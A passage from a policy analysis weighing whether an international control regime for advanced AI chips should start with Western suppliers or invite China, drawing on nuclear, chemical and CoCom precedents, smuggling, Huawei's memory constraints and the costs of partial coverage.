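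Smuggled chips also lose value faster than machine tools do. If the world's computing capacity keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, the 660,000 smuggled chips will fall from 3.9% of the total to 1.2% after one year and 0.4% after two, even if none of them breaks. China would have to keep buying to maintain its share, and each purchase would give officials another chance to catch the smugglers. The Australia Group had a similar advantage because buyers of chemical weapons precursors also had to keep purchasing them.

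But an old chip loses value only relative to newer ones, and better methods can make it more useful. According to Stanford HAI, OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matches the much larger Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. If the computing needed for some dangerous capability keeps falling, old chips will eventually be enough for it, just as a 1960s centrifuge can still enrich uranium for a bomb. The short life of chips therefore helps a regime preserve a lead, but does much less to help it keep a particular capability out of reach.

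### A target that also makes chips

China is the regime's target, but it also makes AI chips and could export them. The Soviet Union made computers, but Galeev and Sastry note that it rarely sold them, even to its allies. Pakistan began exporting centrifuges only years after it had bought the parts for its own.

A refused sale can therefore create a customer for an outside supplier. Chinese buyers are already switching. Radar Digital's *Nvidia falls to 34% in China and Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) reports that in the first half of 2026 they bought 1.016 million non-GPU AI chips, mostly from Chinese makers, and that these outsold GPUs. A Western regime would thus help finance the industry most likely to reduce the regime's coverage.

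However, money and customers are not enough. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that SMIC could make tens of millions of processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing) a year for Huawei if it used all its advanced capacity for them. But Huawei lacks high-bandwidth memory, which South Korean firms make and Chinese firms are only beginning to produce in quantity.

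Epoch AI calculates that about a third of the 1.5 million AI chips Huawei will make in 2026 rely on foreign high-bandwidth memory that Chinese firms stockpiled or smuggled, so part of what looks like Chinese production depends on earlier leaks. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. If Huawei then had only Chinese memory, it might make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output. The doubling and quadrupling in the tables are therefore not forecasts, and South Korea may have as much influence as the United States over whether they happen.

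This could change by 2030. Under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Epoch AI roughly estimates that Huawei could make 12 million to 18 million H100-equivalents that year, or 12–18% of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028. China might then have chips to export, and foreign customers who disliked location checks could buy from Huawei instead. American officials have already considered this possibility. In May 2025, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, the Trump administration called for restrictions on the use of Huawei's chips anywhere in the world.

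That leaves about four years for China to join, and the older regimes took much longer to bring in large outsiders. The Nuclear Suppliers Group admitted China 29 years after its first meeting, and the Australia Group admitted India after 33. India, China and Russia all ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention sooner, within thirteen years of the Australia Group's founding, but that treaty has the same rules for everyone. A regime that exists to keep chips from China cannot offer it those terms. China will probably stay a marginal supplier for several years and will probably not join a denial regime before that changes.

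### What partial coverage costs

Partial coverage can still be worthwhile if it costs little, and for chips it may cost less than CoCom's embargo did. IFP, an American think tank, argues that chipmakers cannot get enough of the main inputs to meet demand, so capacity used for Chinese orders would otherwise almost certainly make chips for American customers. It says the 250,000 H200s that Nvidia had made for China took capacity away from American buyers. While the shortage lasts, Nvidia loses little when the US government refuses a sale.

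Makers of chipmaking equipment have more to lose, because China is still one of their main markets. The burden would fall heavily on Dutch and Japanese firms, while American chip designers could sell elsewhere. If the regime's members did not share these losses, they would risk the same resentment that followed the Caterpillar and Komatsu affair.

Customers may also design controlled technology out of their products. Lind and Mastanduno cite American export restrictions on satellites, after which American firms' share of the world market fell from 63% in 1998 to 41% in 2005, though other changes in the industry may explain part of the fall. A chip that reports its location to a foreign government could similarly drive customers away, and the danger will grow once they have a good alternative.

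For the next few years, the benefits of starting with the West probably outweigh these drawbacks, at least for controls on advanced chips, high-bandwidth memory and the machines that make them. The case weakens as the controls cover more products, because with each added product another industry in allied countries could lose sales.

### Inviting China at the start

In the Nuclear Suppliers Group, by contrast, the American organisers invited the Soviet Union before it was a major nuclear exporter, partly because it might become one. China is now in much the same position with AI chips. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* argues that competition need not rule out cooperation, since the United States and the Soviet Union signed arms control agreements while competing to sell reactors and build better weapons.

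O'Keefe, whose plan starts with the West, comes to a similar view. He writes that China has shown some openness to preventing a catastrophe from AI competition, and that his plan would be "seriously weakened" if China's chip industry succeeded and China remained outside. His argument can support admitting China first, though he does not propose that. If the regime will eventually need China, its founders might do better to write rules China can accept than to spend years enforcing rules it has learned to evade. Early membership would also give China less reason to build a rival supply chain.

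The 1975 bargain would be hard to repeat, though. The nuclear rules suited the Soviet Union and required little of it, and the other suppliers were not trying to keep nuclear technology from it. China would presumably ask for an end to the embargo on chips before it accepted checks on them. If the United States agreed, it would give up its main means of slowing a rival in return for promises that nobody can yet verify well.

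An agreement could copy the nuclear guidelines by governing only exports to third countries and exempting both founders' own chips. It would be easier to negotiate but would achieve little. IFP estimates that about 75% of the world's AI computing power is in the United States, and China has at least another tenth. The agreement would therefore leave more than four-fifths of that power ungoverned.

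China would also gain a veto if the group worked by consensus. Russia has vetoed updates to Wassenaar's list since 2022, according to Just Security, and a list of AI chips would go out of date faster than Wassenaar's. Majority voting would avoid this, but neither the United States nor China is likely to let other states outvote it on advanced AI.

### How the answer depends on the aim

If the aim is to slow China, the precedents give qualified support to starting with the West. The founders control most of the supply, China's shortage of memory gives them several years, and CoCom's record suggests that even leaky controls can extend a lead. This aim does not require China to join. The regime would need common controls on chips, memory and equipment, closer attention to smuggling and renting, and some way to compensate the allies that lose most. It would not need a broad mandate or a formal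 bloc. The benefit would shrink as Chinese output grew, so members should judge the regime by China's total access as well as by the number of smugglers they catch.

These precedents are less useful to a government that wants to police Western AI developers. Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Rules for them would mostly come from American domestic law. The Chip Security Act would not help, because it covers only exports.

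The older regimes also did little to restrain their founders. The nuclear guidelines exempted states that already had weapons, and the Australia Group's members gave up their right to chemical weapons through a separate treaty. A supplier regime for chips could still keep a developer from escaping its government's rules by moving abroad, since the developer would need chips wherever it went. Chinese competition would remain a problem even if no Western developer used a Chinese chip, because governments might relax their safety rules for fear of falling behind.

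If the founders want an agreement that China could later join, they need to design it differently from the start. They could test location checks on their own chips, publish the results, and set terms that would apply equally to any country that joined. China might accept these rules more readily than a system built to exclude it. It would have little reason to trust the checks if the founders also used them to enforce an embargo against it, so the founders would probably have to choose between enforcing an embargo and preparing for China to join.

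The founders would also have to make their offer early. On the figures above, perfect enforcement could now cut China's access to new AI computing power by more than half, which gives the West something substantial to trade for Chinese participation. If Chinese output quadrupled and the members' did not, enforcement could cut that access by only about a quarter, and China could ask for more in return for joining.
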